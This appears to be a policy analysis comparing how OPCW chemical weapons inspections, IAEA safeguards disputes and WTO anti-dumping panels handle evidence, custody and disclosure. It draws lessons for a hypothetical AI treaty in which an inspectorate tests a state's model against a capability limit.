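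| 72 hours after the team returns to its base | No document yet, but the team sends its preliminary report to the Director-General, who promptly forwards it to the accused state, the accuser and the Council | No formal right of reply at this stage |
| 20 days after the inspection ends | The draft final report | Identify confidential material and propose changes |
| 30 days after the inspection ends | No document yet, but the final report goes to the Director-General, who promptly forwards it to all member states | Send in its own assessment and take part in the Council's review |

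The state's right to comment on the draft is limited. It has a clear right to identify information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants to keep within the Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff. It can also propose changes to the draft, and the Secretariat must consider them and, "using its own discretion, wherever possible, adopt them". "Wherever possible" suggests that the Secretariat should normally agree, but "using its own discretion" leaves the decision to the Secretariat, and the provision does not require it to give reasons for refusing. If State A proposed changing "116 successes" to "100 successes", an inspectorate under this rule would have to consider the proposal but could still issue the report with 116.

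In ordinary inspections, Part II lets the state have its written comments attached to the final report. Part X does not repeat this rule and prevails over Part II where the two differ, so it is unclear whether a state could insist on an attachment in a challenge inspection. This may not matter much, because the Director-General must send the state's own assessment to the Council and then to every member. State A would want the same right, although its assessment would reach the Council weeks after the preliminary report.

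### Who holds the samples

The rules on samples give the accused state more protection than the rules on reports. Under Part II, the state's representatives take the samples at the inspectors' request, while the inspectors watch. The inspectors may take samples themselves only if the state has agreed in advance. (Investigations of alleged chemical attacks follow Part XI, which lets inspectors collect what they think necessary.) The state can keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate, and can be present for any analysis on site. If samples leave the country, at least two designated laboratories certified by the OPCW must analyse them. The final report must describe the laboratories' equipment and methods in detail.

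The OPCW also has to show who held each sample at every point (the chain of custody). OPCW (2026) describes the procedure in a report on Syria. Staff at its laboratory in the Netherlands check the codes and seals, divide the sample, and pack the portions with positive and negative controls (samples that do and do not contain the substance in question). The designated laboratories check the seals again before they begin. The seals protect against tampering, the second laboratory protects against a mistake by the first, and the controls would expose a laboratory that finds the chemical in everything it receives.

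State A would need an equivalent of the split sample, the portion that an inspected state keeps in a chemical weapons inspection. The closest equivalent is an identical copy of the raw outputs, made as the test runs. The inspectorate could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that can later prove a file is unchanged without revealing its contents. State A's experts and a second laboratory could then regrade the 116 successes. In one respect, copying a file is better than dividing a soil sample, because two portions of soil can differ.

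State A can use a copy of the record to check the grading, but not to correct a badly run test. If the testing agents gave the model the wrong tools, both copies of the record will contain the same flawed attempts. Finding out what the model would have done with the right tools requires rerunning the test, so someone would have to keep a sealed copy of the model.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Managed access protects the secrets of the inspected state, and Part II entitles that state to copies of the data gathered about its facilities. Sharing this data does little harm to chemical inspections, because a method for detecting sarin still works after everyone knows about it. Held-out AI tests lose value once their tasks are known, and the raw outputs would reveal many of those tasks. An AI treaty that copied the chemical rule unchanged would therefore force the inspectorate to reveal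 test tasks whenever it accused a state.

One way around this is to rely more on the second laboratory, which could hold State A's copy and regrade the attempts without showing State A the tasks. The inspectorate could mix in records of attempts at impossible tasks as negative controls. The two laboratories would also need different graders. If both used the same AI model, they might agree only because they made the same mistakes.

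### A procedure without practice

According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection, or a formal investigation of alleged use, since the treaty came into force. The Secretariat cannot start a challenge inspection itself, as OPCW (2025) reminded member states, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency can request a special nuclear inspection without waiting for a state to make an accusation. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called using the procedure "uncharted territory".

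As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had also not taken the basic step of designating a point of entry for inspectors, although much of the timetable runs from the inspectors' arrival there. States have asked for ad hoc missions instead of challenge inspections, in countries including Syria, Iraq and the United Kingdom. Most of what is known about contesting chemical weapons evidence comes from these missions.

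### The dispute over Syria

In 2018, the treaty's members decided that the OPCW should identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW gave the task to a new Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in June 2019. The IIT reports what it has "reasonable grounds" to believe. It is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state broke the treaty.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 in its first report, published in April 2020. Russia, Syria's ally, replied in *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents of the Alleged Use* (2020). Its most substantial complaint was about the custody of samples, which the OPCW had received outside Syria, mostly from the White Helmets, a rescue organisation working in rebel-held areas. Metal fragments from one March 2017 attack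 had arrived only in February 2018, and Russia argued that nobody could prove where they had been in between. It also objected that the report relied on unnamed specialists, that designated laboratories had found different substances in the same samples, and that Syria, as far as Russia knew, had asked for portions of the samples and received none.

The second report, in April 2021, concerned a chlorine attack on Saraqib. Syria called the report "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Russia raised more specific objections in its *Analysis of the Report by the Investigation and Identification Team* (2021), noting that the White Helmets had held the samples for two weeks and that the investigators had no clean soil from the area for comparison. It concluded that the White Helmets must have faked the evidence.

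The OPCW says in its 2026 report that it can document custody from the moment it collects or receives a sample. For anything earlier, it relies on photographs, video, forensic analysis and witnesses, and it bases its conclusions on all the evidence together. This is a reasonable way to deal with a gap in custody, but the gap remains. Russia was right that the early custody of the samples was weak, but this did not entitle it to conclude that someone had faked them. Syria was also partly responsible for the gap because it refused to let the IIT into the country.

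Russia's claim that withholding portions of the samples from Syria was a flagrant breach of the treaty is harder to support. The rules on retained portions are written for samples that inspectors take on the inspected state's territory, and they do not clearly cover material that a third party carries across a border. An AI inspectorate would face the same question if a whistleblower gave it a copy of a model and said that it came from State A. The file would be easier to authenticate than a metal fragment if State A had published a cryptographic commitment to its declared model, because anyone could check whether the leaked copy matched, whoever had carried it. If the model were secret and undeclared, there would be nothing to compare the copy with.

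The IIT's handling of Syria's defence offers a better example to follow. For its fifth report, on a 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita, the investigators tested the claim that such attacks were staged. They considered whether someone had planted a used cylinder and whether the casualties were acting, examined the cylinder's chemistry for signs of staging, and had more than 40,000 possible trajectories simulated. The OPCW cut sensitive passages from the published version but gave them to all member states, including Syria, in a classified document. State A could likewise ask the inspectorate to test whether its grader was wrong and to show State A any passages withheld from the public.

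Better access does not necessarily end a dispute. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which establishes whether an attack took place but not who was responsible, reached Douma after an alleged attack in April 2018. Al-Bab (2018), a website on Middle Eastern politics, reports that the mission's investigators collected 81 of the 86 environmental samples themselves, and sealed and filmed those 81 with Syrian representatives present. The OPCW later gave Syria portions of the remaining 65 samples from Douma, according to OPCW (2018). These steps are close to the protections in Part II, yet Syria and Russia still contested the mission's report when it came out in March 2019.

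The Secretariat published written responses to both countries' questions less than three months after the report (OPCW, 2019). Al-Bab's *OPCW replies to Russian and Syrian critiques of its Douma report* (2019) points out that the Secretariat does not normally debate its investigations in public. The responses were unlikely to satisfy Russia, which declared in July 2020 that it did not recognise the OPCW's power to attribute attacks at all and would not work with the IIT (Russian Federation, 2020). No improvement in custody could have met that objection. Written answers may still help the other member states decide whom to believe.

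The evidence against Syria's former government, which fell in December 2024, has since grown stronger. The new authorities cooperated with the IIT, and in May 2026 the OPCW reported that dozens of undeclared chemical weapons had been found in the country, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). This discovery cannot show where the Ltamenah fragments were for eleven months, but it makes it harder to believe that the accusations were invented. In July 2026, the Council restored the rights within the OPCW that Syria had lost in April 2021 (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026).

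The accused state can also break the chain of custody. Two gas cylinders were central to the Douma case, and the IIT wanted to examine them at OPCW headquarters. According to Al-Bab (2021), Syria would not let them leave the country. The OPCW told Syria not to open, move or alter them without written consent. In July 2021, Syria announced that an Israeli air raid had destroyed both cylinders a month earlier, at a site 60 km from where inspectors had last seen them. Syriac Press (2021) reports that the OPCW had not known about the move and received no answer to its requests for documents. State A would also hold the most important evidence in its own case, the model, which is much easier to alter than a steel cylinder.

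## What can a state demand when the IAEA doubts its declarations?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn their nuclear material into bombs. Its inspectors work mainly from declarations, comparing each state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium with their own measurements. When the two don't match, the state can demand to be consulted, to take part when the IAEA's Board of Governors discusses the question, and to be told the inspectors' results. It can take some disputes to binding arbitration, but not the Board's most damaging finding. It also has no clear right to see evidence that another government gave the inspectors in confidence, and Iran and the IAEA argued about such evidence for years.

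### The model agreement

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) each sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, following a standard text called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 90 requires the IAEA to tell the state its inspection results and the conclusions it draws from them. Paragraph 30 defines the main technical conclusion as the amount of material unaccounted for in a given area over a given period, together with "the limits of accuracy of the amounts stated".

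State A would benefit from a similar rule. If its 200 tasks were a random sample from the larger bank and each attempt were independent, the score of 58% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points at 95% confidence. The true rate would probably lie between 51% and 65%, and the bottom of that range is just above the 50% limit. This margin accounts only for chance, not for a lenient grader.

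On routine visits, nuclear inspectors may go only to agreed points in declared facilities. To go further, they need a special inspection. Paragraph 73 permits one if the state has reported something unusual, such as a possible loss of material, or if the IAEA considers the state's information and explanations "not adequate" for its work. The IAEA does not have to allege a breach. Under paragraph 77, the two sides must then consult "forthwith", and the IAEA may obtain access to more information or places "in agreement with the State".

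If the state and the IAEA cannot agree that the access is necessary, the state can ask the Board to consider the question, and the Board must invite it to take part in the discussion (paragraph 21). Either side can also go to arbitration (paragraph 22). Each side names one arbitrator, and those two elect a chair. The President of the International Court of Justice can fill a seat that stays empty for 30 days. Two of the three arbitrators must agree, and their decision binds both sides. The chemical weapons inspection procedure gives an accused state no comparable recourse.

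Two other paragraphs remove much of this protection. Paragraph 18 lets the Board call on the state to act "without delay" if it decides that the action is essential and urgent, even when arbitration is already under way. Under paragraph 19, the Board may find that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. It can then report the state to the UN Security Council, but must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. Although a state can arbitrate over whether inspectors need to see a building, paragraph 22 expressly excludes from arbitration a paragraph 19 finding and anything the Board does as a result, including a report to the Security Council.

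Under paragraph 19, the Board only has to find that the inspectors cannot rule out diversion, which may be true of an innocent state. Suppose an AI treaty copied this standard, and State A proved that the grader was unreliable. The inspectorate would then be unable to verify that the model was under the limit, so the Board could still make a finding against State A.

### How a special inspection differs from a challenge inspection

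| | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | IAEA special inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Another member state | The IAEA |
| Grounds | A suspected breach | Inadequate information, or the state's own report of something unusual |
| Can the state refuse? | No, unless three-quarters of the Council votes to stop it | Access needs its agreement, but the Board can demand urgent action |
| Timetable | Fixed in hours and days | Immediate consultation, then no fixed deadlines |
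| Choice of inspectors | The state can reject individuals only before it has notice of an inspection | The state can object to an individual at any time, but the Board may take up repeated refusals |
| Samples | The state keeps a portion or a duplicate | The IAEA can obtain duplicates of the state's samples, with no matching right for the state |
| Findings | Preliminary findings, then a draft for comment | Results and conclusions, with no right to see a draft |

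Lawyers disagree about whether a state may refuse a special inspection. In *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?*, a 2013 post on the blog Arms Control Law, Dan Joyner argued that a state can refuse without breaching any obligation because the inspection is only a request. On his reading, access requires the state's agreement, and even in an urgent case the Board can only "call upon" the state, which in international law means urging it rather than ordering it.

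The wording of paragraph 77 gives him some support. But under the same paragraph, disagreements about access go to a process that can end in binding arbitration, which would make little sense if the state could always refuse. The Board had also taken the opposite view from his twenty years earlier, when North Korea refused access.

### North Korea in 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The following month, it declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and the two did not match. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the mismatch suggested there was plutonium North Korea had not declared and waste the inspectors had not seen (IAEA, 1993). He also said that the analysis could not show whether the missing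 plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

Another government then supplied satellite pictures. IAEA officials had visited a building near the plutonium plant in September 1992, and their hosts had told them that it had one storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed what looked like a waste store being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. Waste was worth looking for because it is hard to hide, with each kilogram of plutonium leaving about 200 cubic metres of it. The officials had seen another suspected site on the September visit, decided that it was not nuclear and stopped investigating it.

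North Korea learned a good deal about the case against it. Blix and his experts went through the inconsistencies with its atomic energy minister over two days in Vienna. Senior officials then went to Pyongyang, and an inspection team spent nearly two weeks in discussions there. The formal request for a special inspection, on 9 February 1993, named the two sites and attached a list of the main inconsistencies, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Blix told the Security Council that the Board had seen the satellite pictures in closed session, but he did not mention giving them to North Korea. A spoken account from PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes this as the first such presentation to the Board about a particular state.

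North Korea answered that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme, and that the IAEA should not have used information from a third party. In March, it called the American intelligence fabricated. It argued that if it gave in, the United States would demand access to one military site after another. The IAEA replied that its doubts had begun with its own samples and North Korea's own figures, and that it could not then ignore what it knew about the sites. It offered to discuss ways of protecting unrelated military secrets, much as in managed access.

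The Board declared access "essential and urgent" on 25 February and asked Blix to report within a month. On 12 March, North Korea announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, just over seven weeks after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and, separately, found that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. Blix had reported that refusing access was itself non-compliance with the articles on special inspections and urgent action, a reading that Joyner later rejected.

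North Korea does not seem to have asked for arbitration, and it might not have gained much by doing so. Once the Board had called the matter urgent, pending arbitration would not have suspended the Board's demand. Read literally, paragraph 22 might have let North Korea arbitrate the finding of non-compliance, since the Board did not make that finding under paragraph 19. But the Board's paragraph 19 finding was enough to take the case to the Security Council.

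After talks with the United States in June 1993, North Korea suspended its withdrawal and claimed a "unique status" under which it owed the IAEA only the inspections needed to keep existing monitoring going. The IAEA told its General Conference in 1994 that the agreement was still fully in force and that inspections could not depend on political talks with another party. In March 1994, North Korea let inspectors in but refused to let them wipe surfaces for samples in part of the plutonium plant. The IAEA's *Communication dated 20 April 1994 received from the Permanent Mission* (1994) records North Korea's argument that the agency would use the results to "frame up" new inconsistencies. The Board found North Korea in further non-compliance. North Korea never permitted the special inspection, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

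Despite the outcome, the IAEA's case gave North Korea a fair chance to answer. The central evidence was North Korea's own plutonium, waste and figures, which it could analyse for itself. The inspectors used the secret pictures mainly to decide where to look next.

### Iran and the "alleged studies"

The IAEA's case against Iran relied much more heavily on other governments' documents. These described three lines of work, which the IAEA called the "alleged studies": a project to make "green salt" (a uranium compound used on the way to enrichment), tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile's re-entry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. Each alone might have had an innocent explanation, but documents that tied them together would be far more damaging.

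In August 2007, Iran and the IAEA agreed a work plan for settling their disputes. Iran quotes the plan in a note that appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 14 December 2012 received from the Permanent Mission* (2012). Under the plan, the IAEA would "provide Iran with access to the documentation it has", and Iran would give its assessment "upon receiving all related documents". These promises do not quite match, because letting Iranian officials read a document on a screen might count as access even though they would not have received it.

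In its report to the Board of 26 May 2008 (GOV/2008/15), the IAEA said it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was "not authorized to provide copies to Iran". Other governments had shown the agency some further documents without letting it keep them, so it could not show those to Iran at all. They included the documents that supposedly linked the green salt project to the missile work and so made the rest of the material look like evidence of a weapons programme.

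Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, said in June that releasing documents that posed no proliferation risk, including those about the links, would clearly help the investigation (ElBaradei, 2008, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*). In September, he called on the governments that had supplied the material to let the IAEA share it with Iran. He also acknowledged that the IAEA had not detected any use of nuclear material in the alleged studies and, apart from one document about uranium metal, had no information that Iran had designed or made the nuclear parts of a weapon.

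Iran called the documents forged and asked for originals, or at least copies. It sent the IAEA a 117-page assessment of what it had seen, but acknowledged that some of the content was correct, including names of people and organisations. ElBaradei replied that Iran should then explain which parts were true, which were invented and which concerned work with no nuclear purpose. Iran had not supplied the information to support its account, or given the IAEA all the documents and interviews the agency had asked for.

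Both complaints were reasonable. Correct names do not authenticate a document, because any competent forger would include them. But Iran did not need the originals to say what the people named had been working on. To prove a forgery, however, it needed at least copies, so that its experts could check dates, signatures and formats. The IAEA knew this from experience. In March 2003, ElBaradei had told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, which IAEA experts could determine because they had the documents.

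By 2012, Iran was asking how the IAEA could pursue allegations without original documents and expect the accused country to prove its innocence. The dispute also covered Parchin, a military base where the IAEA suspected explosives tests. Iran said that inspectors had already visited the base twice in 2005, and that it would let them return once both sides had agreed on a procedure under which the IAEA delivered its documents topic by topic. The IAEA wanted access sooner.

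In December 2015, after Iran reached a wider nuclear deal with six powers, the IAEA assessed that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. If that is right, Iran's blanket denials were false, but its complaint about the documents was still fair.

### From satellite pictures to the 2025 finding

Later disputes concerned sites that the IAEA said Iran should have declared. In 2024, the IAEA maintained that containers from a former pilot plant at Varamin had ended up at a depot in Turquzabad. Iran objected, in IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), that this inference depended on a single poor-quality satellite picture, that thousands of similar containers move around the country, and that the allegations came from Israel. This reply would have been strong if the picture had been the only evidence,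 but inspectors had also found uranium particles at Turquzabad. The particles needed an explanation regardless of who had tipped off the inspectors, and the only one Iran could suggest was sabotage.

Iran had a better procedural case in a dispute over uranium missing from its accounts. Iran says the IAEA took samples in late 2023, promised the results by February 2024 and had still not shared them in June. In May, the IAEA asked Iran to re-evaluate old experiments whose material balance the agency had accepted in 2014. It reported the request to the Board a few days after Iran received it, before Iran had answered. The IAEA may have had good reasons, but paragraph 90 would not have prevented any of this, because it leaves the timing of results to separate arrangements and does not stop the IAEA from reopening a conclusion. An AI treaty could set a deadline for giving State A its results and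 require the inspectorate to give reasons if it withdraws an earlier clearance.

On 12 June 2025, twelve days after a comprehensive report by Director General Rafael Grossi, the Board made the same two findings against Iran as it had against North Korea. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes the Board's findings that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance, and that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. The Board did not find that Iran was building a weapon.

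Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended that agreement in November. In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of that month. In the period covered by its June 2026 report, the IAEA inspected only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. It could not determine what had happened to the 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, before the first attacks.

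The deadlock continued in November. The IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran said it could not discuss monitoring under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

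The IAEA holds that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances, and it gave North Korea much the same answer in 1993, when that country cited a "state of semi-war". This is probably the correct reading of the agreement. But the IAEA is now "not able to verify" because of both Iran's refusals and other countries' bombing, and a paragraph 19 finding does not separate the two causes. An AI treaty could require the inspectorate to state whether it has found a breach, a refusal of access, or a failure to verify for some other reason.

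### When a third state will not release its evidence

Suppose another government, State B, gives the AI inspectorate what it claims are intercepted logs of an undeclared State A model breaking into foreign networks. To protect its source, State B forbids the inspectorate to pass on copies. If the treaty let the inspectorate base a finding on these logs, State A would be in Iran's position. But if the treaty banned all secret material, the inspectorate would lose some of its best leads. Under such a ban, the IAEA might never have heard about the hidden floor in North Korea.

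The North Korean case suggests a compromise, though no existing treaty contains it. The inspectorate could use State B's logs to decide where to look and what to ask, but could not base a finding of breach on them unless State A received copies. If the logs led the inspectorate to the undeclared model, it would run its own tests and could share the raw outputs without State B's permission.

This works less well if State A refuses access, because the inspectorate then has no evidence of its own to share. It could report the refusal, as Blix did, since proving a refusal takes no secret evidence. But State A might refuse because the logs are forged and the site holds real military secrets. If refusal alone counted as a breach, a rival could use forged logs to open up one site after another. The IAEA had found a discrepancy in its own samples before it relied on anyone's satellite pictures. An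 AI inspectorate could likewise require evidence of its own, such as electricity use that does not fit State A's declarations, before it treated a refusal as a breach.

State B should be asked for permission to share the logs when it hands them over. The IAEA promised Iran access to evidence in 2007, but in September 2008 it was still asking those who had supplied the evidence for permission to share it. State B might agree to release an edited version, or to let a few outside experts see the logs in a confidentiality ring. If it refuses any disclosure, the council should at least know that State A has not seen the evidence, and should give that evidence less weight.

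State A would have obligations too. It should not be able to respond only by calling the logs forged, any more than Iran could. If the inspectorate can disclose which computers appear in the logs and on what dates, State A can say whether those computers exist and produce its own records for those days.

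## What do trade-dispute procedures require to be disclosed?

Trade law has detailed rules on what an authority must disclose about how it arrived at a number, a subject arms control treaties barely address. When a country accuses foreign companies of dumping, or selling goods abroad for less than their normal value, it must show them the data and formulas behind the accusation before it makes a final decision, but it does not have to disclose its own calculations. It may also keep evidence confidential if there is good cause, though the affected companies should normally receive a usable summary.

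If the companies' government thinks the country has broken these rules, it can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a panel hears the dispute. The country that accused the companies must then defend how it made the accusation. State A could borrow from the rules for dumping investigations to set out what an inspectorate should disclose, and from the panel's procedure to set out how someone else could review the result.

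### How a choice of formula can create a violation

A dumping accusation rests on a percentage called the dumping margin:

dumping margin = (normal value − export price) / export price.

The normal value is usually the price in the exporter's home market. When there is no suitable home price, the authority can calculate the normal value from the cost of production, plus overheads and profit. The authority ends the case if the dumping margin is below 2%. At 2% or above, the importing country may charge an extra import duty if the dumped goods are harming its own industry.

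In September 2009, China's Ministry of Commerce began investigating American chicken, days after the United States had raised tariffs on Chinese tyres. About half of the chicken that American companies sold to China was feet, which are a delicacy there but almost worthless in the United States, as Alcover and Crowley (2019) explain in *China – Broiler Products*. The American producers divided the cost of raising a chicken among its parts according to each part's sale price, which assigned very little of the cost to the feet, while the ministry divided it by weight.

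Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chicken costs $4 to raise, and that its feet make up 4% of its weight but only 1% of its sales value. The feet cost 4 cents to produce if costs are allocated by sales value and 16 cents if they are allocated by weight. If the feet sell in China for 10 cents and every price is reported accurately, allocating by value shows no dumping, while allocating by weight shows a margin of 60% (ignoring overheads and profit).

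State A's score similarly depends on its scoring rule, and the WTO panels' response would be useful to it. The first panel in *China – Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duty Measures on Broiler Products* held in 2013 that an authority may reject a company's own accounts but must explain why (Prusa and Vermulst, 2014). A second panel, ruling in 2018 on whether China had complied, accepted that the ministry could reject the producers' method. The panels did not forbid the ministry to divide costs by weight, but the second found that it had not explained why it left feathers, blood and viscera out of the weight. Leaving them out raises the cost assigned to every remaining part.

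### Essential facts

Article 6.9 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement requires the investigating authority to disclose the "essential facts under consideration" before its final decision, early enough for the parties to defend themselves. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, has interpreted these as the facts that matter to the decision, including those that support the opposite outcome. An inspectorate under this rule would therefore also have to disclose the attempts that did not go against State A.

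The 2013 trade-dispute panel on chicken listed what an authority must disclose about a dumping margin. The right column below applies that list to State A by analogy.

| Dumping investigation | State A's case |
|---|---|
| **Required:** data behind the normal value and the export price | The record of each attempt |
| **Required:** the sales used to compare the two | Which attempts counted towards the score |
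| **Required:** adjustments that make the prices comparable | Attempts excluded or rescored, for example because of cheating |
| **Required:** the formulas applied to the data | The scoring rule and how the grader applied it |
| **Not required:** the calculations themselves, including files and spreadsheets | The inspectorate's own working files |

The Chinese ministry gave each of the three American companies it examined a written description and a table of results, but left out most of the formulas. It told Pilgrim's Pride that it had corrected "partial formula setup mistakes" in the company's figures, but did not identify the mistakes or the corrections. It told Keystone that the facts had not changed since the preliminary decision, although it mentioned some adjustments to costs and export prices. Keystone's duty rate had meanwhile risen from 44% to more than 50%. The panel found that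 all three disclosures broke Article 6.9.

China had argued that the companies could trace its references to documents they had submitted. A panel partly accepted the same argument in a dispute over steel tubes from Japan and the European Union, reasoning that a description could be enough when the exporter already held the data. The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in *China – HP-SSST* (2015). An exporter that has submitted thousands of figures cannot know which ones the authority selected, so the authority must let it "understand clearly" which data went into the margin and how the authority used them. Otherwise, the Appellate Body added, the exporter could hardly spot an arithmetical error or check that the authority did what it claimed.

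State A would be in a weaker position than the tube makers, who at least had their own sales records. State A has the model but no record of what the model did in the inspectorate's test. Telling State A that the score came from its own declared model would not help it find 16 wrongly counted successes.

### Why calculations matter more in an AI test

When the United States returned to the WTO in 2016, the Office of the United States Trade Representative complained in its first written submission in *China – Broiler Products* (2016) that China had again withheld both the data and the margin calculations. The 2018 panel agreed with the United States on seven of its nine claims, but not on this one. It repeated that an authority must disclose "data and formulae, but not the calculations". The United States had relied on the steel tubes ruling, which requires disclosure of the "calculation methodology",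 but the panel answered that a methodology is different from the calculations made with it.

This distinction makes sense for a dumping margin, because a company with all the data and the formula can calculate the margin itself. If its answer differs from the authority's, one of them has made a mistake. Alcover and Crowley are less sure that the distinction always works, and suggest that an exporter dealing with a generally secretive authority may need the calculations to understand the result.

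For State A, the distinction would work if the grader were a simple program, because State A could run it on the same records and should get 116 again. But an AI grader may reach different verdicts when it reads the same record twice, so its instructions and the records would not show State A which attempts the grader passed the first time. State A would therefore need the verdict on each attempt and any reasons the grader recorded, even if an inspectorate's lawyer called these "calculations".

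State A could answer that lawyer by citing the steel tubes ruling, in which the Appellate Body required authorities to disclose the factual basis for each intermediate finding as well as the final one. "Attempt 73 succeeded" is an intermediate finding, and the 58% figure only summarizes 200 such findings.

The chicken panels also dealt with companies that do not cooperate. An authority that fills gaps with substitute information must disclose what it asked for, why it turned to substitutes and which ones it used. An AI treaty could apply this rule if State A refused access and the inspectorate estimated its model's abilities from, say, a leaked copy or electricity use. State A would have given up the chance to supply better evidence, but it would still know what the estimate was based on.

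### When evidence stays secret

Article 6.5 protects information that is confidential by nature, such as a trade secret, and information supplied in confidence. In both cases, the supplier must show "good cause" for secrecy. The authority must then assess that reason objectively, weighing the supplier's interest against the harm to other parties' ability to defend themselves.

In the steel tubes case, the Chinese tube makers that had requested the investigation submitted four reports and asked the ministry to keep the full texts secret. For two of the reports, they explained that the institute behind the research feared losing future sales and the cooperation of third parties. The ministry repeated this explanation in a footnote and granted the request. The Appellate Body found that China had broken Article 6.5 because nothing showed that the ministry had assessed any of the requests. It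 did not decide that the reports should have been public, and there may well have been good cause to keep them secret.

Article 6.5.1 also normally requires a party supplying secret information to provide a summary detailed enough "to permit a reasonable understanding of the substance". In exceptional cases where a summary is impossible, the party must explain why. In the chicken case, the Chinese industry association had blanked out the figures in its tables and supplied graphs with lines but no scales. China argued that readers could work out a range for production capacity by combining clues from different parts of the document. The panel replied that the other side had no duty to piece together its own summary. The ministry could not fix the problem by publishing its own analysis later, either.

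These rules would have improved Iran's position in its dispute with the IAEA, where governments could block the release of documents by withholding permission. Under the trade rules, State B would have to explain why its intercepted logs should stay secret, and would normally have to write a summary. If the authority finds the request for secrecy unjustified and the supplier still refuses to provide even a summary, the authority may disregard the information under Article 6.5.2 unless other suitable sources show it to be correct. This partly resembles the compromise suggested by the North Korean case, in which an inspectorate could follow secret leads but would need its own evidence before finding a breach. In trade law, however, an authority with good cause may still rely on secret evidence that the exporter has seen only in summary.

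The inspectorate has good cause to keep held-out tests secret, because it wants to use them again, but it would be judging its own request for secrecy. An AI treaty that borrowed Article 6.5 would need someone outside the testing team to decide whether each task had to stay secret. In the summary, the inspectorate could then describe a task without giving it away. For example, it could explain that the model had to take over a simulated mail server, that it used a password it found in a backup file, and that the grader passed it because the target file's contents appeared in its answer. A chart of success rates by type of task, without the number of attempts, would be little better than the graphs without scales. It is a separate question how much of the test design State A should see beyond a summary.

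### Proving who received what

Poor record-keeping was also decisive in both chicken cases. In July 2010, the US government asked the ministry for a hearing at which it could confront the Chinese industry, a right under Article 6.2. The ministry held an "opinion presentation meeting" with American officials alone. China later told the 2013 panel that it had telephoned the other parties and that none had wanted to come. The panel ruled against China because it had no record of the calls.

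In 2018, the panel considered a claim by the United States that the ministry had not given Pilgrim's Pride the original data during the new investigation. China produced a six-tab spreadsheet and a written explanation. The United States accepted that Pilgrim's Pride had received both, but argued that the company still could not reconstruct its original margin of 53.4% or see what had changed. The panel found that the United States had not shown why the explanation was inadequate, adding that "the mere allegation of an omission does not amount to proof". The claim about Keystone failed because the ministry had no proof that the company had authorised the lawyers who asked for its data.

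Alcover and Crowley had the impression that China won this point more because the United States failed to prove its case than because the ministry was trying to be transparent. The panel's approach is ordinary legal practice, but it is hard on a party that has to prove it did not receive something. An inspectorate could avoid the problem by keeping a signed list of every file it sends to State A, with the date and the recipient's name. The inspectorate should have to prove that it sent any file not on the list.

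### What happens before a WTO panel

The second stage follows the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding. The two governments first consult, normally for up to 60 days. If consultations don't settle the dispute, the complaining government can request a panel, usually of three people. The panel receives written arguments and holds a hearing, then receives written rebuttals and holds a second hearing.

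Each panel also adopts working procedures. A set that the WTO published in 2023 requires each side to submit its evidence no later than the first hearing, except for evidence needed for rebuttals or answers to questions. A side that submits other evidence later must show good cause, and if the panel admits it, the other side gets time to comment. A similar rule would stop an inspectorate from defending its finding against State A with new tests that State A had no time to examine, and would stop State A from withholding its best evidence until the final day.

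Article 13 lets a panel seek information and technical advice from anyone it considers suitable. Governments should answer its requests promptly and fully, and in *Canada – Aircraft* (1999) the Appellate Body held that a panel may draw conclusions from a refusal. In State A's case, each side holds something the other needs. A reviewing panel with these powers could ask the inspectorate for the grader and State A for the model, and draw conclusions if either refused.

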